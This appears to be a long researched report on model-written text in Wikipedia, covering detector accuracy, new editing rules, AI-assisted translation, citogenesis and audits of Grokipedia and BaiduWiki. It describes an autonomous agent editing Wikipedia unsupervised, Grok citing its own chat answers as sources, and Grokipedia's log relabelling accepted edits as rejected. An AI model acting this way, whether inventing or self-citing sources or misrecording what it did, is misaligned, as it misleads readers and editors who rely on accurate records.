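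Four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, were more than 93% accurate when OpenAI's GPT-4o had written a Wikipedia article from a given title. On the editing tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where guessing would score about 50%. Detectors that Quaremba and colleagues trained for each task did much better, averaging about 91% on English summaries. But they were only 64% accurate on single English sentences rewritten for neutrality, in which the model may have written just a few words.

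Quaremba and colleagues also found that one detector trained on whole articles relied heavily on superficial marks, such as the symbols that models put around section headings. An editor can remove those quickly, so the 5% from August 2024 mostly reflects people who let a model do everything and didn't tidy up afterwards.

Pangram wasn't one of the detectors in this test. Before adopting it, Wiki Education ran it on years of its students' past work, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. That suggests a low false positive rate, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many older articles were checked. Zero hits in 500 articles, for example, would still be compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.6%. The check also doesn't show how much model-written text Pangram misses.

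When model-written text is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is very low. Suppose a detector catches 80% of model-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 new articles, 1,000 of them model-written, it makes 800 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so a flag is right about 90% of the time. Among 10,000 older articles, only 20 of them model-written, it makes 16 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so a flag is right about 14% of the time, and an editor who trusted it would mostly damage human-written articles.

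For this reason, English Wikipedia's editors use detectors with some caution. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that a high score is not enough to justify quick deletion. Volunteers start from a suspicious sentence, open the cited source, then look through the editor's other recent edits. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, they found that the German and French sources were real but irrelevant. The French one was about a different creature, and the volunteers could remove the text without proving who or what had written it.

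### New pages, surviving pages and old pages

Model-written text may well have increased a lot between August 2024 and late 2025, but the estimates of 5% and 20% don't show that it quadrupled, because they come from different detectors and the later one includes drafts. Many newcomers have to submit a draft for review before it can become an article, and reviewers reject many drafts.

Suppose people submit 1,000 drafts, of which models wrote 200. If reviewers accept 10% of the model-written drafts and 40% of the others, 20 model-written drafts and 320 others become articles. Models wrote 20% of the submissions but only about 6% of the accepted articles. The real acceptance rates may be quite different, but any competent review would reduce the model-written share somewhat.

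The fall to 15–16% in early 2026 is also hard to interpret. Stricter rules may have deterred people, or text from newer models and more careful users may be harder to detect. The March 2026 ban came too late to explain most of the fall.

English Wikipedia adds few new articles relative to its size. It has about 7 million articles and gains roughly 500 a day, or 180,000 a year. If models wrote 20% of a year's new articles and none were deleted, those articles would make up about 0.5% of the total.

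To look for an effect on the existing articles, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, counted words instead of trying to classify each article. They had GPT-4o-mini revise a set of Featured Articles, which are those that editors consider the best, and noted which common words became more or less frequent. They then tracked such words through yearly copies of articles in eight categories, including art, physics and sports, from 2018 to 2025. For a single word, their estimate of the share of model-influenced text comes to

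share = (actual frequency − expected frequency) ÷ (expected frequency × *r*)

Here *r* is the proportional change that the model causes in a word's frequency. Suppose a word normally appears 100 times per million words and GPT-4o-mini's revisions double this, so *r* is 1. If the word now appears 101 times per million in Wikipedia, the estimated share is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. The real calculation combines many words and subtracts the pre-2023 trend, because Wikipedia's vocabulary was already changing.

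By January 2025 the effect was around 1% in some categories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate varies with the choice of words. It also depends on one model's habits. People who have read a lot of chatbot prose may start writing "crucial" and "additionally" themselves, and the method can't distinguish their writing from pasted text.

Still, 1% is more than new articles could easily explain. If models had written 5% of the articles created in 2023 and 2024, those articles would have made up about 0.3% of the total by the end of 2024. So if the estimate is right, either these categories grew unusually fast or much of the influence came through edits to existing articles, which counts of new pages leave out.

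None of this directly measures how much model-written text stays. To measure that, someone would have to follow a sample of flagged articles and paragraphs for a year or two and count how many of the words were left. Some of the text does seem to last. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told a Wiki Education panel that some flags on her students' work came from model-written text already in the articles they were editing.

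### The rules since 2025

English Wikipedia's editors had discussed restrictions since 2023 but agreed on little. An administrator explained in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) that earlier proposals failed because people who wanted a rule found each version too vague or too rigid. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Measure on English Wikipedia |
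|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may quickly delete articles that show clear signs of unreviewed machine text |
| 24 November 2025 | A guideline tells editors not to generate new articles from scratch |
| 5 December 2025 | An edit filter begins looking for possible model-written text |
| 20 March 2026 | A new guideline prohibits using models to generate or rewrite article content |
| 16 September 2026 | A filter begins looking for citations that may come from a chatbot |
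| 24 September 2026 | The editing software warns users who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata |

The quick deletion rule exists because an ordinary deletion discussion takes about a week. It suits the most careless cases, such as an article that still contains the chatbot's opening line to its user. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports one argument for the rule, that volunteers must be able to delete bogus text as fast as others can produce it.

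The guideline of November 2025 was two sentences long. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced it in full on his blog. It did not cover adding model-written paragraphs to an existing article, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. By early 2026, complaints about language models were taking up more and more of administrators' time. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said people were "being overwhelmed".

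Editors approved the broader guideline, on writing articles with large language models, in March by 44 votes to 2. It has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of the suggestions after checking them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under a separate set of rules. Within a week, editors had tightened "refinements" in the first exception to "basic copyedits", the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

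The copyediting exception is narrower than it sounds, because a model can change a claim while tidying a sentence, as GPT-4 did in its neutrality rewrites. The guideline also requires more than stylistic evidence before editors punish anyone, which protects people who write like a chatbot.

Other editions make their own rules. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Its editors may use a model to proofread their own text or look for sources. They may also translate with one, but only if they know both languages and check the result carefully. German Wikipedia has considered an outright ban. On Chinese Wikipedia, parts of the project for cleaning up model-written text were still placeholders in October 2026, as 林 notes. But developers switched on the pasting warning for all the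 other editions on 8 October.

### A ban or supervision?

Supporters of the ban mostly point to the work of checking model-written text. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A chatbot can write an article with 20 citations in a minute. If a volunteer needs ten minutes to find and read each source, checking the article takes more than three hours. Wiki Education's staff needed a month for their 178 flagged articles.

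Autonomous agents make the imbalance worse. In early March 2026, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day", on a scale no human editor could match.

Editors used to judge a stranger partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject. Sage Ross of Wiki Education says this no longer works because of chatbots. Promoters once had to work at imitating Wikipedia's neutral tone, and now chatbots do it for them. He adds that obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits so quickly.

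Some editors also care about who writes the articles, whatever their quality. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care about having humans write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. David Lovett, another veteran, thought the new guideline wasn't strict enough. Jimmy Wales was slightly more open to AI in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026). He would not let AI edit directly, because invented facts remain a serious problem even with newer models, but he thought agents could help by alerting editors to niche news they had missed.

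The best evidence for supervised use comes from Korean Wikipedia. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies WikiVault, a tool that a Korean editor built with support from Wikimedia Korea and released in spring 2025. Editors mainly use it to translate English articles. A language model translates the text, and the software repairs links, citations and templates. WikiVault can also search the web and write a short draft with references.

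WikiVault's developers added several safeguards. Editors have to switch it on in their settings, which keeps out most casual users. They see a notice that they must review the result, and the software attaches a visible tag to every edit. Over roughly ten months, only 55 editors used it. They created 7,607 of the edition's 68,642 new pages (11.1%) and added 27.0% of all new text, measured in bytes.

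Song and colleagues also found that WikiVault articles were substantially longer than comparable new articles, and that people read them. But editors soon couldn't keep up with reviewing the extra output, the same problem that worried the English editors, even though only a few dozen experienced people were using a tagged, purpose-built tool. They organised new review drives and eventually limited how much anyone could use the tool.

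The study has some limits as a guide to policy. Length and page views don't show whether the translations are accurate or whether the sources support them. Song and colleagues interviewed ten users of the tool, most of them experienced editors. One interviewee later joined the research team as a co-author but did not analyse their own interview. The case also fits the rules of English Wikipedia, which allows translation with a model too. English editors have less to gain from it, since theirs is the largest edition and the one that others translate from.

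The strongest argument for supervision may be the tag, which lets anyone list the edits made with WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia, check them and count how many survive. English Wikipedia's ban gives people who still use a model a reason to hide it, and detectors are worst at finding limited, careful use. The ban could therefore reduce model-written text but make what remains harder to find. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much text the ban deters, which nobody seems to have measured.

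Editors identify model-written text partly by its style, so they will tend to remove text that is promotional or oddly formatted and leave text that sounds like Wikipedia. This protects the encyclopedia's style fairly well but does much less to control which facts it emphasizes or which views it favors.

The argument that text takes more effort to check than to write could weaken if checking becomes as easy as writing. According to 林, one volunteer has already built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, although Lebleu warns that it still makes mistakes.

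### Translation and the smaller editions

Machine-made articles are much older than chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) recounts that the first Wikipedia bot to write content turned American census results into articles. Automatic methods have produced more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated over a million in the Egyptian Arabic edition. The Cebuano and Swedish editions also contain millions of such articles.

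Traditional bots, rather than language models, wrote most of this text. A bot takes values from a table and puts them into a fixed sentence, such as "X is a village in Y with a population of Z." If the table is wrong, an editor can correct it and run the bot again. A language model can make a different error in each article, so an editor can't fix them all by correcting one table.

Small editions have the most to gain from translation and the fewest people to check it. An editor told Song and colleagues that Korean Wikipedia had about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors, so each Korean contributor has about four times as many articles to look after as an English one. Some editions are far smaller than the Korean one.

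The English edition has also had trouble with translations. Contractors for an organisation called OKA translated articles by pasting them into popular chatbots, and editors found errors that the chatbots had introduced, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*. OKA instructed its contractors to make sure that the meaning hadn't changed, but a contractor who checks a fluent paragraph quickly can easily miss a changed date or a citation attached to the wrong sentence.

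Even an accurate translation affects neutrality. Song and colleagues found that WikiVault imported English Wikipedia's facts along with its editorial judgments, including what to cover and how to present it. Suppose the English article on a dispute between Korea and Japan gives four paragraphs to American newspapers' reactions, because its editors mostly read American newspapers. That may be a fair application of due weight to English-language sources, but Korean editors working from Korean sources might have given those reactions a sentence. Some of WikiVault's users adapted what they imported, and others focused on Korean subjects that the tool couldn't easily produce.

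Translation probably makes the editions more alike in what they emphasize, and perhaps in stance, even if the model makes no mistakes. The differences between the Dutch, English and Serbian accounts of Srebrenica show that this would sometimes be an improvement. It would also spread English errors and slants to editions with fewer people to notice them. Articles that a model wrote in one language can be translated too. A detector may treat these as ordinary translations, and it may also flag ordinary translations as chatbot writing. Brooks and colleagues found 57 articles by one prolific Italian editor that Binoculars flagged and GPTZero did not. All were translations from French.

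### When a model writes the source

A ban on model-written articles doesn't stop an editor from citing a model-written website. The French technology news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considers largely AI-generated. In November 2026, LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* reported that French Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Next and Wikimedia France, which supports the encyclopedia's volunteers, organised a December clean-up that aimed to deal with 31 of the sites in 31 days.

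Thirty thousand references is a lot of work for volunteers but not a large part of French Wikipedia, which has more than 2.5 million articles. Some may also be harmless, because a site that publishes mostly generated text today could have had human reporters when an editor cited it, and a generated story can be correct. At the average of about 14 references per site, 31 sites would account for only about 430 of them, but the volunteers will presumably start with sites that editors cite much more often.

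Ordinary publishers use models too. In a side experiment, Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero on press releases from United Nations country teams. It rated as many as 20% of the 2024 releases at least 50% likely to be entirely AI-written, compared with 12.5% in 2023 and 1.6% in 2022. Many of these may be translations that a knowledgeable official approved. An editor can reasonably cite such a release for the UN's position, and has no practical way to avoid model-written text in sources altogether.

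False claims are more of a problem, because they can go round in a circle. Wikipedians call this citogenesis. Here is how it might happen to an invented number in an article about a dam:

1. In March, someone asks a chatbot to expand the article and pastes in "The dam displaced 4,000 villagers." The citation is to a real history of the river, which gives no number.
2. In April, a model-written news site publishes a story for the dam's anniversary. The model has looked up the Wikipedia article, and the story repeats the 4,000 without mentioning where it came from.
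3. In June, a careful editor checks the history book, finds nothing, removes the citation and tags the sentence "citation needed".
4. In July, another editor searches for the number, finds the anniversary story, cites it and removes the tag.
5. The next year, a newspaper reporter takes the number from Wikipedia. An editor replaces the anniversary story with the newspaper article, which is a better source by Wikipedia's standards.

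The sentence now passes a simple verifiability check, since a reader can open a reputable newspaper and find the number. Three publications give the same number, but all of them got it from one chatbot's answer. If Wikipedia removed every model-written site from its references, the claim would still stay, because the last citation is to a human reporter.

Wikipedia's rules forbid citing a source for a claim that the source took from Wikipedia. The editor in July could have caught the problem by checking when the sentence first appeared and noticing that the news story was published a month later. Volunteers can check this with tools such as WikiBlame, which finds the edit that added a given piece of text. But a later date is only grounds for suspicion, because a reporter might have found the same number in an archive. Most editors trying to fix a "citation needed" tag have little reason to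 suspect that the source copied Wikipedia.

People were creating these circles long before ChatGPT. Models make the first two steps easier, and a generated news site can repeat a claim within hours. Developers who then copy the web for training collect the article, the anniversary story and the newspaper report. The wording differs, so deduplication will probably keep all three, and the next model will be trained on what looks like good support for the number.

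### Fewer readers to notice

Wikipedia relies on readers to find mistakes, and it now has fewer readers. Human traffic has dropped 8%, according to Kitson, while visits from AI companies' bots have grown. Wales called the drop "meaningful" but "not a disaster". The Wikimedia Foundation blames both generative AI and social media.

The evidence that chatbots caused the decline is weak. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes earlier comparisons of page views as only loosely suggesting a decrease after ChatGPT's release. Huang and colleagues found that page views fell slightly in some scientific categories in the second half of 2024, and that they also fell for the best articles in German, French and Spanish, most sharply in Spanish. They did not attribute these declines to language models. Other research reviewed by Song and colleagues found that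 the effect on readership varied by topic and that editing had hardly changed.

An 8% fall in readers shouldn't make much difference to how long errors last. If each reader has the same small chance of correcting a mistake, the average mistake survives about 9% longer (1 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.09). But this average covers very different articles. Thousands of people a day will still read a false sentence in Elon Musk's biography. If the sentence is in an article about a village or a beetle, which might get a handful of human visitors a week, a chatbot may repeat it to more people than ever read it on Wikipedia, and those people can't edit the article from the chatbot's reply.

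## What changes when a model writes the whole encyclopedia?

On 27 October 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its Grok model writes and edits. Volunteers can't revert Grok's changes or outvote it on a talk page, so Grokipedia is the closest existing example of Wikipedia without the community that enforces its rules. At launch, Grokipedia kept Wikipedia's choice of subjects and much of its text, but it changed the sources considerably and the portrayal of politicians mostly in the direction Musk wanted. BaiduWiki, which the Chinese company Baidu launched in January 2026, differs because models translated its articles from an encyclopedia with other rules.

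### Who controls the text?

Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Outsiders still can't see many of Grok's processes, and CJR, a journalism magazine at Columbia University, reported that it is unclear how much Musk can affect Grok's decisions. One person the magazine interviewed called Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

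A registered reader who spots a mistake can highlight the passage, propose a change and cite a source. Grok approves or rejects the proposal and makes any change itself. A writer for Prospect had to use this process to correct an invented book subtitle. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes an experienced Wikipedia editor, known as Belmont, who had suggested more than 100 changes. She described the task as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind. As an experiment, she pointed Grok to a blog post in which Savage listed errors in a Grokipedia article, and asked it to confirm and correct them.

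In the first few months, Grok took a median of about three minutes to decide on a suggestion, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. By comparison, Wikipedia's editors needed several days to agree on two sentences about Musk's gesture. DiResta and Robertson collected 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 pages and found that Grok's own accounts had made 57.8% of them. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of the rest. Before the spring of 2026, Grok accepted about three-quarters of the factual corrections.

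DiResta and Robertson found no decisions on suggestions after late April, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting when they published their findings in August. They also compared copies of about 480 articles that an internet archive had saved before and after 24 April, and none had changed. Several readers had tried to add that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had gone public in June. Nobody outside xAI could correct anything for five months. Adair notes that updates resumed in late September.

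The edit log is unreliable too. After Grok rewrote much of the encyclopedia on 14 March, the system could no longer find many of the passages that readers had highlighted, so it relabelled accepted changes as rejected. It did this to nine of the ten launch-week edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, although the article seemed to include what they had proposed. Grokipedia's readers therefore lack the dependable record of earlier versions that allowed volunteers to repair Croatian Wikipedia.

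### Why it isn't a clean experiment

Comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia can't isolate the effect of removing the volunteers, because Musk launched Grokipedia to replace an encyclopedia he considered too liberal and called "Wokepedia". If Grokipedia's articles are further to the right, the cause could be xAI's instructions, Grok's training or the lack of anyone to object, and we can't tell which from the articles.

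The similarities are just as hard to interpret. Many of the articles copy or adapt Wikipedia's, and LSE Impact of Social Sciences (2025) points out that Grok probably trained on Wikipedia. When an article resembles the original, this may only show that Grok had access to the original. A better experiment would give one model the published sources that Wikipedia's editors used, withhold Wikipedia's articles, and have the model write each article with and without instructions to follow NPOV.

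Grokipedia has also changed since the first studies. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found that Grok's articles on 1,394 politicians averaged about 15,500 words at launch and 6,500 in the next version. Findings from 2025 about length and style may no longer hold.

### Coverage: the same subjects, rewritten selectively

*What did Elon change?* compared nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles (883,858) with the Wikipedia articles of the same names. (Harold Triedman, one of its two authors, works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of the Wikimedia Foundation.) Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles received 69% of Wikipedia's page views that month.

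Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that, with other features held equal, a Wikipedia article with few views had a 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia and one with very many views had an 83% chance. At launch, Grokipedia therefore had the same gaps that Wikipedia's notability rules create, and it also left out many of the obscure subjects that Wikipedia covered. It has since grown to more than 6 million articles, but the main comparisons cover only articles that appear in both encyclopedias, so they can't show whether the additions fill gaps in Wikipedia.

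*What did Elon change?* measured how much Grok had rewritten by dividing the articles into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens and comparing the chunks' embeddings. Identical passages score 1. The 56% of Grokipedia articles that carried Wikipedia's licence averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some articles without the licence still contained passages identical to Wikipedia's. The one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India began with the same sentences as Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

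These scores detect copying well but are poor at picking up a change of stance. The two sentences about the United Nations and its 160 wars would probably have very similar embeddings, even though they imply opposite things.

Grok changed articles on controversial subjects more than others. Articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial had an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest. About 93% of these controversial articles lacked Wikipedia's licence, compared with 44% of all Grokipedia's articles. Grok also rewrote biographies and articles on politics and history more often than articles on sport or technology. Hadad and colleagues found that articles with many references or recent reverts were especially likely to be rewrites. However, they counted every article without the licence as a rewrite, which would put the Mejia article in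 the wrong group.

The articles that Wikipedia rates in its highest classes were among the most likely to lack the licence, while those in the lowest classes were more often close copies. So Grok replaced much of the text that volunteers had worked on hardest and kept many of their unfinished articles.

The extra length does bring in some material that volunteers missed. Adair's Wikipedia biography is 700 words long, has no errors and contains no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's version has 5,600 words and a section on criticism, along with 32 errors. Adair gives it credit for the added context, and thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find such details. (A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball coach of the same name and credited him with 20 home runs in a season.)

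### Sources: more of the web, less scholarship

The launch version of Grokipedia had nearly twice as many citations as the matching Wikipedia articles, and more of them were to poor sources. *What did Elon change?* found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Among Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects, the figure was 21.7%. Part of the difference arises because articles with more citations have more chances to include a bad one. Per citation, blacklisted sources were a little under four times as common in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

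Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list is slightly unfair, because xAI never promised to follow it. The study also used a separate set of ratings that combines several experts' judgments of news sites, and Grokipedia relies more on poor sources than Wikipedia does by both measures. Domains with the lowest expert ratings make up three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but still only 0.03% of Grokipedia's total. The worst sources are a very small part of the encyclopedia. The neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, for example, is cited 42 times.

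In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared the kinds of sources Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite, rather than their quality. In September 2026 they matched 1,000 of Wikipedia's most revised articles with Grokipedia's versions and had a model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories, such as journalism, scholarship and government. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while scholarly work made up about 27% and 10%. Grokipedia's citations were 2.7 times as likely as Wikipedia's to point to campaign groups and think tanks, and 4.9 times as likely to point to posts, videos and other material by private individuals.

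The shift away from scholarship appeared in every broad subject. The table shows the share of scholarly sources in the average article.

| Subject | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| History and society | 36% | 14% |
| Science and technology | 35% | 25% |
| Geography | 29% | 12% |
| Culture | 14% | under 5% |

This seems to contradict the launch study, which found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. But the launch study classified sources by website, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work itself. If a Wikipedia editor cites a historian's book through Google Books, the launch study counts it as a general web portal, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues count it as scholarship. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. A model that finds its sources by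 searching the web will probably cite papers and web pages more readily than a specific page of a book.

A second model agreed with the first model's classifications on 82% of a sample of 400 citations balanced across the eight categories. On 50 of the citations where the models disagreed, two people agreed only 30% of the time. Some categories are evidently hard to separate, especially news and opinion, but the difference in scholarly sources looks too large to come from classification errors.

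Grok also spreads its citations more evenly across articles. Grokipedia's articles average about 21 citations per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 5.5, while Wikipedia's average 34, with a standard deviation of 16.0. Wikipedia's editors must cite challenged statements, so one would expect citations to cluster around disputes. A model that has learned that encyclopedic prose contains citations would probably add them at an even rate, though xAI's instructions could also produce this pattern.

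None of these counts measures whether a source supports the claim. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that Adair started, found a Grokipedia citation that didn't. The article on the Canadian singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with one new line, which said that her father had died in May 2021. The citation led to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. Wiki Education found the same failure in its students' model-written articles, but on Grokipedia no volunteer could simply delete the sentence.

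Grok sometimes cites itself. The launch version of Grokipedia contained 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared. In one, a user asked it to "dig up some dirt" on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. Grok ended its reply by calling the dirt "some solid, some speculative", and Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cited that reply for a claim about a food contamination scandal. In the earlier dam example, the false number had to pass through a news site and a newspaper before it looked well sourced, but a chatbot that cites its own answers can skip those steps.

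### Framing and tone

Most of the relationships between people stayed the same. Hadad and colleagues took 395 pairs of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories and had software reduce the sentences to links between people, organisations and places. If an article reports that Senator Mark Kelly credited Donald Trump with helping to arrange a deal, the program records a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. For each person or organisation they then calculated

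balance = (supportive links − hostile links) ÷ (supportive links + hostile links)

They did this separately for the links to a person and the links from that person to others. For more than three-quarters of those compared, the two encyclopedias gave similar results. Since Grok started from Wikipedia's articles, the similarity probably reflects copying more than what Grok would have written on its own.

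The opening sections differed more. A model classified each sentence by whether it praised the subject and whether it focused on conflict. Articles that contained a lot of praise in one encyclopedia tended to contain a lot in the other, with correlations of 0.47 for American politics and 0.65 for geopolitics. The correlations for conflict were 0.41 and 0.65. Much of Wikipedia's framing therefore persisted, but individual articles could still differ considerably, particularly in American politics.

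Hadad and colleagues found that the American political articles that changed most in Grokipedia, including those on Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, had more praise and less about conflict than Wikipedia's versions. These results don't support the claim in their introduction that Grokipedia's language is more conflict-oriented and moralised. The study didn't measure moral language, a gap that matters because moral wording may strengthen the stance of a model that trains on it.

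Some of the rewritten articles emphasise controversy, depending on the subject. *What did Elon change?* gives the examples of Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal. Musk's own article, at launch, left out the gesture that had taken up so much of Wikipedia's talk page. These changes affect which facts stand out as well as how they are framed. A reader could find every sentence in two such biographies true and still come away thinking that only one of the people is controversial.

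Other changes put a disputed judgment in the encyclopedia's own voice. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States traces the subject from the partisan newspapers of the 18th century. Grokipedia's defined it as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news outlets. An editor following NPOV would have attributed that claim and covered the other views. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes the opposite problem in the article on vaccines and autism, which gave a prominent place to discredited writers with retracted papers. Like the deniers' figures in the Croatian article on Jasenovac, this looks balanced and violates due weight. (DiResta had a grievance of her own, since Grokipedia falsely claimed that her research team had censored 22 million tweets.)

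There is less evidence about tone. Adair complains that his article explained one fact-checking scale eight times, and the baseball article said that a spell as a manager showed "readiness for higher-level responsibilities". That phrase resembles the promotional style that Wikipedia's volunteers see in other model-written text. But nobody seems to have compared how often Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles hedge or attribute claims.

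### An audit of 1,394 politicians

The largest test of political slant is *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, from July 2026. It covers members of government from many countries who served between 2016 and 2023. The researchers collected both encyclopedias' articles on 26 March and asked four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) to rate each one from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. Separately, they used political scientists' ratings of each politician's party on nine scales, including economic policy, immigration and populism. They then fitted

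Wikipedia's rating − Grokipedia's rating = α + β₁*x*₁ + … + β₉*x*₉

Each *x* is the party's position on one scale, measured in standard deviations from the average. A negative β means moving up that scale makes Grokipedia's article more favourable relative to Wikipedia's.

The judges considered 39% of Grokipedia's articles biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Bias more often favoured the politician than went against them, especially in Grokipedia. The strongest pattern was on economic policy (β = −0.226). Grokipedia's rating rose by 0.221 for each standard deviation a politician was further right, while Wikipedia's showed no significant trend. Politicians who were more supportive of LGBT equality tended to have slightly more favourable articles in Wikipedia (+0.077) and less favourable ones in Grokipedia (−0.095).

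These effects are modest on a five-point scale, but together the nine party scales and differences between the judges explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with only 6% in Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were also more favorable to politicians whose parties support free elections and democratic norms, which doesn't fit a simple account of right-wing bias.

The matched design compares two articles about the same person, so the politician's record can't by itself explain the difference between them. This avoids the problem that scandals posed for Rozado's study of Wikipedia.

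### Is the audit circular?

The judges used a definition of neutrality based on NPOV, Wikipedia's own rule, so Wikipedia's articles ought to score well. To see whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

Only about 50 of the 800 ratings in this check changed between favourable, neutral and unfavourable when the definition was removed. In the full study, Wikipedia's articles were rated neutral 9.2 percentage points more often than Grokipedia's, or about 37 extra neutral ratings in a sample this size. Removing the definition could have closed that gap only if nearly all 50 changes had narrowed it, so the definition probably isn't the cause of the gap.

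But the models may not need to be given the definition. All four almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. If they learned from it what an encyclopedia sounds like, they may rate its articles as neutral partly because the style is familiar. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. This rules out a simple preference for its own text, but it doesn't show that Grok's rating is independent, since Grok probably learned from Wikipedia too.

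The size of the gap also depends heavily on which model is judging. Claude rated 34.7% of Wikipedia's articles neutral and 15.2% of Grokipedia's. Without Claude's ratings, the average gap falls from 9.2 points to about 6. The researchers used no human raters.

The political pattern is harder to dismiss as circular. A preference for Wikipedia's style would lower Grokipedia's ratings in general, but it wouldn't make articles about right-wing politicians in particular look too favourable. Left-leaning judges might see flattery in a fair article about a conservative, but the same judges found no significant economic slant in Wikipedia. They may react this way only to Grokipedia's style. It would help to have people with mixed politics rate the articles with the encyclopedia's name removed. For now, there is fairly good evidence that Grokipedia treats economically right-wing politicians more favourably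 than Wikipedia does, and weaker evidence that it is less neutral overall.

### BaiduWiki: other rules, translated

BaiduWiki went online on 30 January 2026 and had more than a million articles within days, in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. Baidu used AI agents, including its own Ernie model, to translate the articles from a selection of the 30 million in Baidu Baike, its Chinese encyclopedia. Baidu started Baidu Baike in 2006, the year after the Chinese government began censoring Wikipedia. The government has blocked every edition since 2019.

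People write Baidu Baike's articles, but Baidu owns the site and has to comply with Chinese censorship. The translating models may therefore start with text that is already missing a subject or a view. If the Chinese article on Tiananmen Square leaves out the killing of protesters in 1989, an accurate French translation will too, and a test of translation quality won't detect the omission.

A model can write every word of an encyclopedia with little influence over its content. WikiVault's translations brought English Wikipedia's editorial choices into Korean, and BaiduWiki could bring Baidu Baike's into five languages. BaiduWiki could also add much that Wikipedia lacks, because Baidu Baike's Chinese contributors know people, places and books that few English-speaking editors have heard of. Nobody seems to have compared BaiduWiki with Wikipedia in a published study, as has been done for Grokipedia,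 so there are no figures for either effect.

### Do other models use these encyclopedias?

Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but much less often than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson report that Ahrefs, a search analytics company, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers by March 2026, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. The exact ratio depends on which questions Ahrefs tracked, and Grokipedia's visibility in search engines has risen and fallen sharply, but its share was clearly small.

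How many people read Grokipedia directly is less certain. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, but Grokipedia's own software recorded more than 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama alone between the launch and August. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of those views came from bots.

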